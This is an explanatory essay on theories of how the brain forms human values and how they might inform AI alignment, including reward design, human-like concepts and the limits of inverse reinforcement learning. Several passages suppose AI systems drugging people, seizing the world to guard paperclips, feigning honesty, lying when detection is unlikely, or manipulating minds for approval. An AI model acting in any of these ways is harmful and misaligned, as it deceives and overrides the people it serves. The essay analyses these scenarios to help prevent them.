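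### How a frown could cause shame

Innate detectors can respond to visible things such as spiders and geese, but not to what another person thinks, which shame depends on. Byrnes's solution begins with an assessor that has learned to predict when a person will cringe, for example when someone punches her in the stomach. Her concept of another person being punched shares some neurons with her concept of being punched herself, so seeing someone else punched should produce a weaker version of the same prediction. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second. It need not be kind, since someone might enjoy seeing a rival in pain.

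The steering subsystem would still have to distinguish a person's own feelings from someone else's. Byrnes proposes that detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people switch on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). This signal briefly draws attention away from the person's own body, so the steering subsystem can treat any feeling the assessors predict at that moment as someone else's.

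Suppose a young researcher makes a mistake in a talk and sees a scientist she admires frown. Her brainstem detects a face and switches on the signal. Her cortex represents his disappointment with some of the same neurons that represented her own past disappointments, so her assessors predict an unpleasant feeling, which the signal marks as his. Because she admires him, a circuit in her steering subsystem turns his displeasure into a negative reward for her. If she hated him, the same circuit would make his displeasure enjoyable. The ordinary learning rules then pass the negative value back to earlier steps, such as giving a talk without rehearsing it. Her brainstem doesn't need a concept of "scientist" or "talk" for any of this to happen.

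Byrnes supports this account partly from his own experience. When a friend is disappointed in him, he feels guilt most strongly at the moment he imagines that disappointment. But he warns that people rarely notice such brief shifts of attention, so introspection can do little to confirm the mechanism. He also supports the account by saying that he can't think of another way to build most social instincts, but the strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly he has searched for alternatives. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

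### Laughter

Laughter is easier to test because researchers can hear it and rats produce something similar. Byrnes's *A Theory of Laughter* proposes that the steering subsystem makes a person laugh when she is with others and the subsystem has some evidence of danger but stronger evidence of safety. Play lets young animals practise for dangerous situations, and a signal such as laughter or a dog's play bow makes a mock fight less likely to become a real one.

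In babies, tickling and peekaboo provide the mixture of danger and safety that triggers laughter. As a child grows, her assessors learn which other situations provide it, and the danger in these can be embarrassment or a loss of status as well as physical harm. An adult might then laugh when a friend insults her affectionately, though her brainstem could not recognise an insult. Jokes may work by making the listener switch rapidly between an alarming interpretation and a harmless one, so that the danger and safety signals are present at nearly the same time.

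The evidence supports the general location of the laughter circuits better than the proposed rule for when to laugh. The Asterisk essay reports that researchers have found these circuits in tickled rats. Medical Xpress (2023) describes how a team got rats used to a human playmate, tickled them, recorded their squeaks and brain activity, and concluded that the periaqueductal gray is essential for play and laughter. This structure is in the midbrain, so it belongs to the steering subsystem, although the essay places the circuits that detect when to laugh in the hypothalamus. The finding doesn't show that the structure weighs danger against safety. According to BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter*, people with laughing seizures often have damage in the hypothalamus, but others have damage at the front of the frontal or temporal lobes, which are part of the cortex.

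Byrnes admits he doesn't know which neurons carry out the rule. A reader commenting on *A Theory of Laughter* proposed that humour comes from noticing a second interpretation of a situation, and said he didn't track danger when he made up jokes. Puns that threaten nobody seem to favour the reader's account, while tickling favours Byrnes's. Researchers could compare the two by measuring laughter at surprising reinterpretations that involve no threat.

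### Evidence for the theory

The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits Byrnes's view, because a learning subsystem could be fairly uniform, while circuits for many separate drives would need many types of cells. But these regions also regulate breathing, hormones and body temperature, so we might expect them to be varied even if Byrnes were wrong about values.

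Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mouse has company again. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another set of hypothalamic neurons that controls mating based on a mouse's internal state and social contact. These findings are good evidence that a need for company can begin in the steering subsystem. They don't show how such a need could become linked to a concept like "colleague", since a mouse can recognise company by touch and smell.

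A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the remembered song, so the reward depends on a standard the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of a learning centre. This resembles Byrnes's idea that separate signals train separate assessors.

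Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) used a computer model to show that crude innate signals can teach complex concepts. They assumed that infants have an innate detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The thing causing the movement is often a hand, so infants can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can recognise hands and faces can then learn to tell where someone is looking.

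All this makes the theory plausible, but nobody has yet shown an assessor connecting a learned social concept to an innate reaction. Byrnes suggests starting with a brainstem circuit that detects faces, tracing where its signals go, and testing each target as a possible source of the "thinking of a conspecific" signal. According to the Asterisk essay, testing the whole theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

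### Concepts with feelings attached

Byrnes mainly explains how innate reactions become linked to learned concepts. Others have tried to define the values that result. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person was previously rewarded, and that the person now values for their own sake. The feeling attached to each concept, which he calls its affective gloss, encodes at least part of the brain's value function.

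Sotala begins with the question of where rewards come from. He uses a definition by Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward function for a species is the one that leads to the greatest reproductive success on average:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an animal's life with reward function r, F(h) is its fitness, and the average is over the environments it might live in. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, agents could not increase their fitness in the first half of their lives. The best reward function still rewarded them for learning simple skills in that period, because they needed these skills later. This could explain why children enjoy play that brings no other reward.

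A learner also benefits from treating situations alike if they lead to similar rewards. DeepMind's Atari-playing program learned to represent scenes from the game *Space Invaders* close together when they had similar value, even if they looked different. Sotala thinks that human concepts are organised similarly, and that feelings behave as a value function should. Feelings depend on the person's state, as when a familiar street seems threatening at night. They also spread from an event to things that might lead to it. Someone afraid of snakes may begin to dread the zoo, and then any conversation that might lead to an invitation there.

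The main difficulty is that wanting and liking can separate, so the feeling attached to a concept doesn't always determine what a person does. Sotala focuses on liking because the values that matter to us seem to involve it. This is a reasonable view about which human evaluations deserve respect, but not a finding about how the brain encodes value. He also concedes that his theory doesn't fully explain inner conflict and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It can describe a smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it can't explain why the smoker so often smokes anyway.

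### Shards

Inner conflict is easier to explain if a person has many separate values that become active at different times. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that values are influences on decisions, which they call shards. In their theory, past rewards create each shard and particular contexts activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a person who finds it rewarding when a friend smiles. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. These thoughts gradually form a "friendship-shard", which makes the person more likely to seek the friend's company when the friend is nearby.

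Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly specify a fear of death, because they can't locate the concept of death in a brain that hasn't yet formed it. They conclude from this grounding problem that genes provide fairly crude reward circuits, which the brain uses to learn its values. The theory explains why a man can keep to his diet at home and abandon it in a sweet shop, where a different shard (a learned influence on decisions that depends on context) is active. It also explains why people don't simply pursue reward. A woman whose friendship shard formed around her friend may refuse a pill that would give her the same pleasure without him.

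Critics object that many values are partly heritable. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%, and political values are about 40% heritable. One critic argues that if being unable to locate values in the finished brain stopped genes from shaping them, genes could not build an eye either. This comparison is unconvincing because a retina develops in much the same way in everyone, while the concept of a colleague depends on the life a person has led.

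Values can also be heritable if they are learned from crude rewards. Suppose parents praise two children equally for sharing their toys, but the praise is worth a reward of 1 to one child and 0.2 to the other. If sharing has no other consequences, the learning rule will eventually give it a value of 1 in the first child and 0.2 in the second. Identical twins would tend to find praise equally rewarding, so they would resemble each other in generosity even without a gene for sharing. Twin studies often find that a shared upbringing makes little difference to values, which is harder for the theory to explain, though friends and other experiences outside the family might matter more.

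A more serious objection is that people acquire many values without any obvious reward. They hear what a good person does, imitate others and reason about what they have heard. A woman can become a vegetarian after reading one book, before anyone has praised her for it. A defender of shard theory could reply that the book drew on a concern for animals that earlier rewards had formed. But if defenders can propose a suitable earlier reward for every change of mind, the theory becomes difficult to test. It also has no rule for deciding where one shard ends and another begins.

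### Values learned from language

In 2023, Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, gave culture a much larger role in forming values. He thinks human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which people acquire by learning to predict what others say and do, much as a language model learns from text. In his view, innate drives affect these concepts but are only loosely connected to them.

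Millidge argues that innate rewards give people little guidance once they have enough food, warmth and safety, so they use their model of the surrounding culture to decide what they *should* do. People talk constantly about fairness, loyalty and kindness, so these concepts become prominent in that model. Praise and blame attach rewards to them, and repeated use turns them into habits of thought.

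On this account, feelings can also spread between ideas through association alone. Suppose a voter rates her party's tax policy at +8, and her feeling about a new policy is that rating multiplied by how strongly her brain associates the two. With an association of 0.1, she rates the new policy at +0.8. If she hears the two praised together until the association reaches 0.5, her rating rises to +4, although she has learned nothing about the new policy's merits. Millidge thinks this helps explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are so often correlated.

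Millidge considers much of his account speculative. Its weakest point is the claim that innate rewards become scarce in a comfortable life. If Byrnes is right about social instincts, a comfortable person receives innate rewards and punishments all day from smiles, frowns and silences. Millidge's account also needs some innate social reward, because a person can know which actions her neighbours call kind and still not care about being kind. He relies on praise and blame to make her care, but there must be some reason she finds praise rewarding. She may therefore learn much of what she values from her culture, but care about it largely because of an innate wish for approval.

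### Whether values reduce to valence

Some AI safety researchers have suggested that all these concepts and shards matter only because of their valence, the felt goodness or badness of a thought. On this view, the brain uses valence to rate both its predictions and its possible decisions, so understanding human values requires finding out how neurons produce it. Byrnes, who also gives valence a central place, argues that a person choosing between the sofa and the gym must eventually do one or the other, and that a single signal is the only sensible way he knows to settle the choice. But people using the priority heuristic and honeybee swarms, both discussed earlier, can reach decisions without putting a single value on each option.

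The proposal also can't explain every choice by felt goodness, because the cocaine users favoured a dose too low to feel. If valence instead means whatever signal drives choice, it explains more, but it is no longer the goodness or badness that people experience.

A critic of the proposal accepts that the brain may compute valence but denies that this is what people mean by "values". He thinks values are patterns in what people do, say and intend, and so belong to a higher level of description. A chess program's moves all result from electrical currents, but we couldn't tell from a list of voltages that it tends to protect its king. The defender of valence agrees that the higher level matters, and claims only that an account of values would be incomplete without the neuroscience.

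The critic is right that valence leaves out what a person cares about. Imagine two people who feel equally good about giving $50 to a charity, one because she wants to cure blindness and the other because his friends will admire him. The valence is the same, but if they learn in private that the charity cures nobody, she will probably stop giving and he may not. An observer could predict this only by knowing what each of them cares about. Valence might explain why their values move them to act, but their values can't consist of valence alone.

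### How far innate reward determines adult values

All four accounts include some innate rewards and a great deal of learning. They differ on how much of an adult's values the innate rewards determine. Byrnes expects many specific social drives, Pope and Turner expect simpler reward circuits, and Millidge expects drives to matter mainly when basic needs are at stake. Sotala's definition is compatible with any of these views, since he allows many sources of reward.

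Isolated children grow up with human genes and little human culture, but they are a poor test of these theories because they usually lack affection, stimulation and language all at once, and all the theories predict that this would harm them. Even on Byrnes's theory, an assessor needs experience to learn from, and might miss a critical period as a gosling can. Children who grow up in affectionate families but without a language they can use, as some deaf children do, would be a better test. If they develop much the same loyalty, shame and sense of fairness as other children, values can't depend mainly on language.

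Differences between cultures show how much learning can change what people have feelings about. Sotala summarises the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of Orissa, in India, where temples have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. People who grow up with such rules may find the idea of sacredness obvious. Haidt also suggests that people may permanently absorb the norms of those around them between the ages of about 9 and 15. Researchers could test this by comparing people who emigrated at different ages.

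Cultures can differ in their values and still share the same innate drives. A smoker might once have impressed her friends by lighting a cigarette and might now embarrass them. Her attitude to smoking in public could reverse while her wish for their approval stayed the same. A society whose members mostly did not care what anyone thought of them would be stronger evidence against Byrnes's theory.

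Studying people with congenital insensitivity to pain could test Byrnes's account of empathy. Someone who has never felt pain can't have trained an assessor on her own reactions to it, so if Byrnes is right, seeing a stranger hit his thumb with a hammer should not make her wince by that route. She might still respond to his cry or expression, which she could connect with her own distress at other things, so researchers would need to show her the injury without his face or voice. If she winced as other people do, the response would probably have another source. If she felt nothing at first but still thought it important to prevent his pain, she would have acquired a value without the innate reaction that usually accompanies it.

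Psychopathy may show the reverse. Byrnes says the drive to feel liked or admired is apparently almost absent in some psychopaths. He takes such variation as a sign that the drive is innate, since people also differ in their sensitivity to pain and hunger. This is an observation, not an experimental result. If correct, it counts against the idea that culture alone is enough to form values, because these people grow up hearing the same words for right and wrong as everyone else. A man who could explain exactly why a colleague felt humiliated, but did not mind, would have learned the concept without the value. However, his indifference could also come from a difference in how he learns, or from years of bad relations with other people. To separate these causes, researchers would have to follow people like him from infancy and measure how rewarding they find a smile before they can understand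 talk about kindness.

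## Giving AI human-like drives or human-like concepts

A man who understands that a colleague feels humiliated but does not mind has the concept without the drive. An AI system could have the same gap, or it could be designed to care about suffering but often fail to recognise it. Researchers have proposed three ways to narrow these gaps. One is to give an AI some knowledge of human emotion before it starts to learn what people value. Another is to give it concepts like ours, so that it extends value judgements to new cases as a person would. The third and most ambitious is to give it social drives of its own.

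### Starting from what mammals share

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that has to cook dinner. It might work out that the family dog is nutritious without realising that the family loves it. Sarma and Hay accept a common view in AI safety, that such a robot should begin uncertain about human values and learn them by watching people, for example through inverse reinforcement learning. But it must begin with some assumptions, and they would take these from research on emotion in mammals. Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems, mostly beneath the cortex, that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, play, and the panic or grief of separation. Sarma and Hay think that human values are the product of these systems, shaped by human thought and several thousand years of culture.

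A good starting assumption reduces the evidence a robot needs. Suppose a robot sees an animal asleep on a child's bed, and this is four times as likely if the family keeps the animal as a companion as if they keep it for food. A robot that starts at even odds would move to 4:1, or 80% confidence that the animal is a companion. A robot that accounts for how readily mammals form attachments might start at 9:1 and move to 36:1, or 97%. The first robot would need three such observations to be at least as confident.

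However, the care system does not determine which creatures a person will care for, which is what the robot needs to know. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that on a farm the same animal may be both companion and food. They are also unclear about whose emotions they mean. They sometimes treat the seven systems as facts about people that the AI should know, and sometimes as the AI's own goals, as in the phrase "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". The difference matters for rage, because a robot should know that its owner would be furious if it cooked the dog, but it does not need to feel rage itself.

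This proposal would need neuroscience to supply a reliable account of the shared systems and how they differ in strength. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, add a layer of rewards that only humans have, such as those of storytelling and gift-giving. They say the most immediate step is to replicate the key findings, because so many scientists doubt the reliability of published work in biology and psychology. They also set up a project to collect candidate studies. Neither paper reports an experiment, but Sarma and Hay suggest one that would infer goals from videos of people and of other mammals and compare the results.

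### Judging actions alike as people do

The proposal about concepts has been easier to test. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue that an AI will learn people's values faster, and do less harm while learning, if it judges how similar actions are in the way people do. For example, an AI reprimanded for stealing sweets should be able to infer that stealing money is also wrong without having to try it.

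Their programs predict the score of a new action from the scores of similar ones. In the simplest case, the program knows the scores of two actions, y₁ and y₂, and the new action is equally similar to both:

prediction = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each known action, d is the similarity of the known actions to each other, and scores can be positive or negative, with 0 as neutral. Suppose people rate stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper at −40 and refusing to pay a taxi driver at −30, and d is 0.4. The program then evaluates demanding a car from an orphanage. If it sets c at 0.6, as people might, it predicts a score of −30. If it sets c at 0.2, it predicts −10 and is more likely to try the action.

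Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 such actions. For each of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and enjoyability, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were to one another. The researchers then built programs that took their similarity judgements from 20 language models. On each of 1,000 turns, a program chose one of ten actions and received roughly the human rating as its reward. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

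For nine of the ten qualities, programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's chose better among the new actions:

| Quality | Correlation between human-like similarity and average score on new actions |
|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 |
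| Difficulty | −0.24 |

Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is the exception because it depends so much on who is doing the action. The low figure for enjoyability may have the same cause. If so, matching the average person's concepts helps an AI learn widely shared standards more than it helps it learn individual tastes.

The evidence about safety during learning is mixed. For morality, programs with more human-like similarity judgements earned higher scores as they learned, but they also took slightly more actions rated below 50. The researchers explain that most of these actions were rated just under 50, and that the programs took far fewer very bad actions.

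As a control, the researchers gave one program similarity judgements based only on the length of each description. By that measure, stealing a quarter is similar to wearing a scary costume to a costume party. While learning about morality, this program took 594 bad actions in 1,000 turns, compared with 38 for a program that used people's own similarity judgements. On new actions, it took 438, compared with 18. The control shows that an absurd set of concepts is harmful, but not that human concepts are better than any sensible alternative. A language model that judges similarity as people do might also be a better model overall. But every program improved when the researchers moved its model's judgements step by step toward people's.

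However, the human judgements may have contained part of the answer. Someone asked how similar theft is to fare-dodging may well consider that both are wrong, and a program that used her judgement would then receive some moral information before its first reward. Asking people to ignore right and wrong when comparing the actions would help show how much this matters.

These experiments used ratings and no neuroscience, although brain recordings might also provide similarity judgements. The researchers also determined the AI's motives entirely. The programs chose kind actions because the researchers rewarded them according to human ratings. If they had reversed the rewards, the same human-like concepts would have helped the programs find the cruellest actions.

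### Writing social drives into a reward function

Byrnes wants to find rewards that would make an AI care about people. He assumes that someone will eventually build an AI that learns much as the human cortex does, and that its programmers will be able to write any reward function they like. He would adapt two human drives for it, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when other people feel good and unpleasant when they suffer. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when other people think well of you, and he believes it produces pride, respect for norms and the pursuit of status.

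The programmers would first have to find out which of the AI's learned concepts stand for human feelings, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes leans toward using interpretability, the study of what the activity inside a network represents, but he says nobody has a complete model of human emotions to guide the search. Next, the programmers would need face and voice detectors, which already exist, to prompt the AI to apply those concepts to the people it met. Finally, they would need reward code that turned the feelings the AI attributed to people into rewards for the AI.

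If the detectors were too narrow, the AI might care as little about some people as most of us care about bacteria. If they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI, because the surest way to make everyone feel good might be to strap them to tables and drug them. Byrnes hopes that pride, which he traces to Approval Reward, would restrain the AI. He argues that there should be some level of sympathy strong enough to do good but too weak to overwhelm the AI's other motives.

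That argument is reasonable, but the right strength may depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose drugging everyone would add 10 units of pleasure and cost the AI 6 units of pride, while leaving people free would add 2 units of pleasure and 3 of pride. If w is the weight on sympathy, the AI prefers the drugs when

10w − 6 > 2w + 3

which happens when w is above about 1.1. A weight of 1 would therefore be safe. Now suppose a more capable AI invents a drug that adds 100 units of pleasure. It prefers the drug whenever w is above about 0.09, so the weight that was safe before no longer is. Programmers who tuned the balance on a weak system could not rely on it in a strong one, unless pride worked as a constraint that no amount of pleasure could outweigh.

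### Finding the brain's own reward function

Byrnes works from a theory of what the human social drives are, but it would be better to measure them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, discusses how researchers could infer the brain's reward functions. Engineers could then copy the useful parts and leave out aggression and the pursuit of power.

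The function they are looking for is more complicated than the single r in the learning rule. It has many components, such as food, sleep, affection and recognition by others. It changes over a lifetime. And many of its rewards are homeostatic, meaning that they shrink as a need is met. A simple version is:

r = |target − level before| − |target − level after|

With a homeostatic drive, someone who is two glasses of water short gets a reward of 1 from each of the first two glasses and −1 from the third. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI with a homeostatic drive would lose interest as the paperclips accumulated. If its target was 1,000 paperclips, it would have no reason to make another, but it might still take over much of the world to make sure that nobody ever stole any of them.

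One way to find the brain's objectives is to train artificial networks on various tasks and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. Mineault and colleagues report that this method has not distinguished well between objectives. On nine vision datasets, the match between networks and brains had hardly improved in six years. In language research, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well.

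They discuss three other routes for rewards in particular. Researchers could trace the circuits that feed the dopamine system in flies and mice. They could apply inverse reinforcement learning to behaviour and compare the result with brain activity. Or they could work backwards from dopamine, since the temporal-difference formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

r = δ + V(current) − γV(next)

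In the earlier juice example, the error on the third trial was 0.25 and the tone's value was 0.75, so the juice was worth 1. This calculation requires the animal's expectations as well as its dopamine signals, and a mistake about the expectations can stay hidden. Imagine two smokers who are each shown a packet and then given a cigarette. As before, α is 0.5 and γ is 1:

| | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
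| Reward from seeing the packet | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward from the cigarette | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value she expects to follow the packet, at first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Errors at the packet and the cigarette, first time | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Errors at the packet and the cigarette, second time | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 and 0.25 |

Anna's and Beth's signals will keep matching no matter how often the researcher repeats the procedure. Yet an AI with Beth's reward function would be rewarded just for looking at packets, and an AI with Anna's would not. To tell Anna and Beth apart, the researcher would have to stop giving them cigarettes. Anna's response to the packet would then fall to zero, while Beth's would settle at 0.5.

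Experiments since 2024 offer mixed support for this approach. Campbell and colleagues studied a circuit in mice that behaved much as the formula requires, and they used it to estimate γ. But if Burke and colleagues are right that dopamine reflects retrospective learning, the calculation would not yield the reward at all. Both groups also studied mice, so their experiments don't show how rewarding a person finds a friend's good opinion.

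### The argument from human goodness

Designers would have a reason to copy human drives, even without understanding them fully, if those drives are what make people good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people act well enough to bring about a good future.
2. Innate social drives are an important part of the reason.
3. Engineers can give an AI similar drives.
4. An AI with those drives would act well for the same reason.

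Byrnes concludes only that a sufficiently human-like AI could bring about a good future. He adds that if people can't bring one about, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. The first premise is hard to dispute if "some people" means a few, but a designer needs to know how likely a given AI is to turn out like those few.

Mineault and colleagues point to humans' history of war, favouritism toward their own group and readiness to be manipulated, and conclude that engineers should copy only selected features of the human mind. Byrnes also favours copying selectively. In his theory, the circuit behind sympathy also produces spite, so he would have the AI regard everyone as a friend.

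This reply weakens the evidence for the argument, which relies on people to show that the drives work. No person has ever had sympathy with no capacity for spite, and the more a designer edits the drives, the less she can learn about the result from human experience. Byrnes himself points out that if an AI understands other people's feelings by briefly simulating them, as he thinks we do, an AI incapable of spite might fail to understand spiteful people. He suggests that it may need a very small amount of spite, or some during training only.

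Cruelty can also come from drives other than spite. A recruit who beats a prisoner to impress his unit is seeking approval, a drive that Byrnes would keep. Byrnes answers that it matters how the approval drive becomes attached to particular virtues. He describes two ways for a man called Bob to become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob's friends may admire connoisseurs, so he takes up wine to please them. Or Bob may love wine first, come to admire others who love it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks an AI that learned honesty in the first way would probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns approval. He would prefer to give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and hope that it came to admire clear thinking and take pride in telling the truth.

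He admits that the plan is convoluted and modelled on his own temperament. Disliking confusion also doesn't necessarily make someone honest, since plenty of people who love solving puzzles still lie.

Human drives may also depend on upbringing and bodily need to work as they do. A child depends on other people for food and comfort for years, and she learns what it is like to be weak. Byrnes suggests that people come to take pride in compassion partly because everyone discovers how useful compassionate people are. An AI that never needed anyone's help might not discover this. He accepts that these drives evolved for a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, and may not have the same effects in a machine, so he would treat them only as a starting point.

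The argument is weakest for an AI far more capable than any person. Suppose a man would gain 5 from a lie but lose 100 in shame if someone caught him. If the chance of being caught is 10%, he would lose an average of 10 by lying, so he tells the truth. If the chance is 1%, he would lose an average of only 1, so he lies. A very capable AI could reduce its chance of being caught almost to zero. If it wanted admiration, it might also find that the most reliable way to get it was to alter people's minds.

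Byrnes argues both sides of this objection at length. His best reply is that fear of being caught does not explain his own honesty. He dislikes the thought of lying even to someone who would not mind, yet annoying people with an opinion he believes is correct hardly troubles him. People also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whose approval they could not win by brainwashing anyone. Such pride is about what kind of person one is, and it could survive a great increase in power. Byrnes also cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed sane and fairly humble. But Lee's power was never absolute, as Byrnes notes, and one politician is weak evidence.

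Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind exist but would not appear automatically. That seems right, so the fourth premise is still a hope. The examples come from people who grew up among equals and could nearly always be caught, so we can't infer from them how the same pride would affect an AI that had never been in that position. Byrnes does not claim otherwise. He expects his favourite plan to fail, but prefers it because the alternatives he knows of look worse.

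### Language models and AI built more like brains

Someone who works on chatbots might object that all this is unnecessary, since language models learn from text and feedback and have no hunger or childhood. If Millidge is right that human values are mostly linguistic concepts, a model trained on enough human writing may already have learned the important part of them.

Wynn and colleagues' results lend this some support. They also gave their task directly to nine chatbots, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 3, which are now old models. Without being given an innate drive, most averaged fewer than one immoral action while learning, and the worst averaged 2.9. Human-like similarity judgements made little difference (a correlation of 0.1 with the average score), probably because the chatbots were already so good at the task.

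But the task shows only that a chatbot, when asked to choose, can tell which action people would approve of. The man who understood his colleague's humiliation could do that too. Whether a model acts on this knowledge when it has a long task to finish depends on what its training rewarded. Designers have to choose those rewards whether or not they take ideas from the brain.

Byrnes's main reply is that he is writing about a different kind of AI. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, as he thinks the brain does, would learn to pursue whatever its reward function rewarded rather than acquire human habits by imitating text, so an error in that function would matter much more. He accepts that his plan is irrelevant if nobody builds such a system. Work on human-like concepts is relevant either way, because any AI that learns from a limited number of human judgements has to extend them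 to cases that nobody has judged.

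## Why choices alone do not reveal values

An AI that extends a person's judgements to new cases needs to know which of her choices express what she values and which are mistakes. Her choices can't tell it this by themselves. Suppose a woman who can have cake or salad for lunch takes the cake 70% of the time. Let d be the value of the cake minus the value of the salad, and let β be her sensitivity, meaning how closely her choices follow value. The choice formula from earlier, known as the softmax rule, then implies that

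β × d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

Many pairs of numbers have this product:

| Sensitivity (β) | Value difference (d) | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She likes cake somewhat more and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She likes cake much more but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −0.85 | She likes salad more but tends to pick what she likes less |

Every row predicts cake 70% of the time, so watching her eat a thousand more lunches would not help.

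In both of the first two rows, she likes cake more. If her sensitivity, β, is the same for all her choices, multiplying every value by ten changes none of her rankings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that an algorithm that assumes the wrong sensitivity learns a rescaled reward. But if her sensitivity varies, the inferred values can be wrong relative to each other. Suppose she also picks one pension over another 70% of the time, but finds pensions so confusing that her sensitivity there is 0.1. An AI that assumed a sensitivity of 1 for every choice would conclude that she cares equally about lunch and the pension, when the pension matters ten times as much to her.

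The third row is worse, because an AI that believed it would serve her salad.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem doesn't depend on the softmax rule. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores her actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes her reasoning, habits, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both R and p from it.

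Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function at all is compatible with her behaviour, because some planner connects the two. A planner could, for example, ignore the reward and simply produce her actual behaviour. Three extreme explanations always fit:

1. She values nothing, and acts as she does anyway.
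2. She values exactly what she does in each situation, and never makes a mistake.
3. She disvalues exactly what she does in each situation, and always makes a mistake.

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. Let −p be a planner that reverses the reward function and then does what p would do with the result. Applied to −R, it reverses the reward back to R and produces the same behaviour as p applied to R. In the cake example, this turns the first row of the table into the third.

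Other kinds of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning are easier to reduce. If the observer knows how a person plans, watching that person in different environments can narrow down their rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if the environments vary enough, what an algorithm learns will carry over to new ones, even if it has not fully identified the reward. But when the planner and the reward function are both unknown, more environments can't separate them, because a planner can specify behaviour in every environment.

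An AI that considered every reward function that fits a person's behaviour would have no course of action that was safe under all of them. Whatever it did, its regret (the value it lost by not doing the best thing) would be at least half the worst possible under at least one of those functions.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program that produces the woman's behaviour has 10,000 lines. No planner and reward function that produce this behaviour can be written in much fewer lines, because running the planner on the reward function would itself be a program for her behaviour. The first extreme explanation needs only those 10,000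 lines and an instruction that every reward is zero, so it is among the simplest.

A sensible explanation must also specify how far she goes wrong in each situation, such as how much an arbitrary number raises what she will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information isn't in her behaviour and would add many lines to the explanation. People disagree about what counts as a mistake, and they change their minds. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some switched after hearing an argument for the other side.

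This part of the argument is a conjecture based on qualitative reasoning. It also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character long. The problem of opposites is harder to avoid, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra lines in any ordinary language. Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be nearly as short.

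Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err, which observation cannot supply. They compare this with David Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from a description of how they are. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. We may therefore still be able to know what other people want, but an AI's designers must supply some of the assumptions, because the AI can't make up for a missing one by observing people for longer.

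Asking the woman which she prefers still requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and some planner would have her say the opposite of what she values. To believe her, we have to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want for lunch. This is a very good assumption, but it is less secure for questions whose wording can change the answer.

### Modelling people's mistakes

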